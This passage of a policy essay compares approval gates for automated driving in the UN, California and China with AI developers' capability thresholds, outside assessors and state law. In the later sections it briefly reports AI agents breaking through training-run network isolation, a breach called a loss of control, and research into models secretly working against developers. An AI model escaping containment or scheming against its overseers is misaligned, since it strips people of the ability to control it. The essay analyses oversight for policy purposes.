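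This flexibility makes the approval authority's judgement very important. Authorities in different countries may accept different arguments, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Switzerland asked in January whether one provision on authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Other countries will therefore often depend on a review they did not carry out.

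In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the FIA, the motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. Regulators are already discussing changes. In October 2026 the European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan could have helped Cruise in 2023, when it took more than three weeks to stop its driverless cars.

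### Supervised systems and the Mercedes approval

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate international rules for Level 2 systems. The carmaker must pass track tests, public-road tests and an audit of its design process, then monitor the system in customers' cars. It does not have to show that the software would be safe on its own, because the driver remains responsible.

The safety argument for these systems depends heavily on the driver. The drafters of Regulation 171 accepted that software might fail to follow every country's traffic rules, and they relied on the driver to compensate. They also recognised that drivers trust a system more and supervise it less as it improves. Their remedy is driver monitoring, with warnings and eventually an automatic stop. They conceded that such monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered, and the test-track drivers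 who hit an object while looking straight at it had passed this kind of check.

Regulation 171 gives officials better crash data than American regulators receive. If a crash deploys an airbag or leaves someone needing medical help, and the system was on within the previous five seconds, the carmaker must notify the approval authority as soon as practical. At least once a year, it must also report the number of such crashes and the distance driven with the system active. The authority can then calculate a crash rate, which NHTSA can't do from its own crash reports.

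Regulators have widened the rules faster than this evidence has accumulated. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a second set of amendments, which would let the system begin manoeuvres by itself on ordinary roads as well as highways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group answered that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This explains why the rules changed so often, but not whether the earlier versions were safe enough. The working party's chair said he would welcome safety data from any country.

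Norway's representative worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would make supervised systems too similar to automated ones. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, called the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Under the amendments, a car may overtake without the driver's confirmation. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must stay on it elsewhere. Drivers who no longer start or confirm manoeuvres have less to keep them attentive.

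In November 2026, for example, Mercedes-Benz announced that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved MB.Drive Assist Pro under Regulation 171. The Level 2 system follows a whole route, including city junctions and traffic lights. Mercedes says it is the first carmaker to receive German approval for such a system. Selected customers can use it from December, but only in Stuttgart and Munich. Mercedes plans to extend it to the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027, partly through updates to cars already on the road.

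The authority decided whether Mercedes could offer the system, and Mercedes decided to begin with two cities. A company can deploy a system less widely than the law permits while it gathers evidence. If 500 customers each used the system for 500 miles a month over three months, they would cover 750,000 miles, enough to reveal common faults such as hesitation at tram crossings. Even with no serious crashes, the rule of three would only show that the serious crash rate was below one per 250,000 miles.

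The authority will hear about serious crashes quickly, but it may learn little else before the national release. Regulation 171 requires the broader report only once a year, and Mercedes plans to cover the whole country within about seven months. The decision to widen the release will therefore depend mainly on the company's own interpretation of its data.

The approval also shows why Mercedes now favours Level 2. Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer would have to make the case that an eyes-off system drives on city streets as well as a competent and careful driver. A supervised system can be used on the same streets as long as the driver is watching.

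### Permits in California and speed limits in China

According to the California DMV's April 2026 announcement, a manufacturer of autonomous vehicles must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete a minimum mileage in each test phase.

| Vehicle | With a safety driver | Without a driver | Total before driverless service |
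|---|---|---|---|
| Light-duty | 50,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Heavy-duty | 500,000 miles | 500,000 miles | 1 million miles |

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that 200,000 of the million miles required for heavy vehicles must be driven in California. Robotaxi companies must also meet rules set by the state's Public Utilities Commission.

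The light-duty minimum ensures that a company has some experience on real roads and has had a chance to find frequent problems, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If people have a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, a car that crashes three times as often still has about a 55% chance of completing 100,000 miles without one. The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

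That safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may hire outside experts to help assess it. Companies objected that the requirement was broader than the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, an industry standard, but the DMV disagreed. Companies also worried about the confidentiality of what outside reviewers would see, and the DMV said contracts would deal with this. Federal practice is much looser. For almost a decade, NHTSA has only encouraged companies to publish their own safety assessments, which tend to be general descriptions, and it doesn't approve them.

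To issue a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the company has tested the system enough to show that it poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The regulations do not define that phrase, so officials can take account of new evidence and unusual designs. But companies can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and critics will find it hard to prove that the DMV accepted too little.

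A permit applies only to the stage that the DMV approved. A company needs an amended permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or different days of operation. An amendment can require more miles and an updated safety case. In 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. It can now reverse only part of a deployment by limiting a fleet's size, speed or territory, or the weather in which it may operate. For example, it could ban a fleet from driving in heavy rain but let it continue in dry weather.

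These rules could still change. The California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have promised to challenge them in court, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

China has allowed Level 3 driving through a few narrow approvals. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved one car from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The Changan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing. A speed limit is convenient to raise in steps because engineers can test the next increase on a track and most of the earlier evidence still applies.

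### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known gates for AI models depend on what a model could do if misused. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach.

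OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

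Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber functions. The Critical rating therefore determined which functions the public received, but did not prevent a release.

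OpenAI's decision to act on "cannot rule out" was important because tests can understate a model's ability, so a developer that waits for proof of danger may wait too long. OpenAI applied stricter controls about three and a half weeks before it confirmed the rating. However, its standard for release, "sufficiently minimize", is as vague as California's "unreasonable risk", and the company that wants to release the model interprets it, rather than a public agency as in California.

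In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed safety cases before training runs. There is no finished model to test at that point, so the case would have to rest on other evidence. Engineers could show that the network isolation resists attack by the strongest existing model, and that a monitor can stop the run. The new model may be better at escaping than the one used in the test, but a company could address this by dividing the run into stages and testing the partly trained model before continuing. If training had required such a safety case, OpenAI would have had to defend its isolation measures before its agents broke through them in July.

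Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, in effect since 24 February 2026, moves away from that fixed commitment and relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

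A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the most capable models may come from companies with weaker safeguards. But the change makes the decision depend on what rivals do as well as on evidence about the model. California does not let a robotaxi company skip its test miles with a safety driver because a competitor is about to launch. A public regulator, unlike a single developer, can avoid the competitive problem by applying the same rule to every company.

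### Outside assessors and the force of law

After that summer's security incidents, developers promised to let outsiders examine more of their work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported on agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

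Depending on the study, assessors can see source code, training data and partly trained models, and can interview staff. This lets them examine much more than a finished product, and makes it harder for a company to present only its best evidence. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face breach covered a single week, while in the new work assessors can follow a training run as it develops. OpenAI still decides whether to continue training or release a model.

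Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside team with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

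A review can still be useful if the developer pays for it. Carmakers pay for their approval tests too, but a public authority designates the testers and can refuse approval. Accenture has no such authority behind it, and a critical report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk. METR was not paid for its review of Claude Opus 5.5, which avoided one of these problems, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

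Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also committed to external auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its agreements with the four assessors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

State law is binding, but it doesn't always require an audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to hire any. Each developer writes its own framework, which can differ from its voluntary policies. Anthropic, for example, publishes its compliance framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. New York's RAISE Act takes effect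 on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a permit before release.

A state can also act after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may lead to compensation or changes at the company, but it comes too late to block the deployment that caused the harm.

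### Limits on conditions and limits on capability

The table compares the main gates. In the last column, "binding" means that a company may not lawfully proceed without passing.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence required | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving under UN Regulation 171 | The system assists safely while the driver watches | Audit, track and road tests, monitoring plan | National approval authority | Yes, in countries that apply it |
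| Eyes-off or driverless driving under UN Regulation 185 | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Audited safety management, several test methods, safety case, monitoring plan | National approval authority | Once in force, in countries that apply it |
| Driverless testing in California | Ready to drive without a safety driver | 50,000 or 500,000 supervised miles, safety case | California DMV | Yes |
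| Driverless service in California | No unreasonable risk | As many driverless miles again, safety case | California DMV | Yes |
| Level 3 driving in China | Safe on named roads at up to 50 or 80 km/h | Product tests and a safety assessment | Industry ministry | Yes |
| Release of a High or Critical OpenAI model | Safeguards sufficiently reduce severe harm | Tests of capability and safeguards | OpenAI's leaders | No |
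| Development and release at Anthropic | Remaining risks are acceptable | Risk Reports and safety plans | Anthropic's leaders | No |

Self-driving car companies gain permission to operate in more conditions as they gather evidence. A company that doesn't know how its system performs in snow has to keep it out of snow, and better sensors help it argue for driving on more roads. Capability thresholds for AI models tend to work the opposite way, because developers add restrictions when they find that a model has become more dangerous. A developer that tests too little may therefore release a model with fewer safeguards than it needs. Requiring safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold reduces this problem, but still depends on the developer to apply the rule.

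Capability thresholds also do not cover many of the decisions that matter most for ordinary users. Anthropic removed most approval prompts from Claude Code by default, and OpenAI let its dots complete purchases. Both decisions changed how much harm an ordinary mistake could do, but neither would have crossed a threshold because neither gave a model a dangerous new skill. By contrast, a California robotaxi company needs an amended permit to operate on an extra day of the week.

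Limits on conditions do little against deliberate misuse. A hacker can describe an attack as an authorised security test, and a list of approved tasks would not show how much damage someone could do with Astra through a stolen account. Agent developers therefore need thresholds for what the model could do if misused, and separate limits on the tools and actions available in normal use.

Three proposals would limit what an agent may do in normal use: Zheng and colleagues' permission levels, Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, and the Singapore Consensus's advice on relaxing approval. None specifies how much evidence should justify a particular permission.

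The rule of three could supply a starting point. A developer that wants an agent to buy office supplies without asking could first collect 3,000 proposed purchases, adding planted errors to check that the people approving them are paying attention. If it finds no wrong orders among the agent's own proposals, it could allow 1,000 purchases without approval, with a spending limit and a right to return the goods, and then review the results before allowing more. It would collect new evidence whenever the model changed or the agent gained a new tool. This requirement would be the hardest to keep, because developers update models every few months and customers can connect a new tool in minutes.
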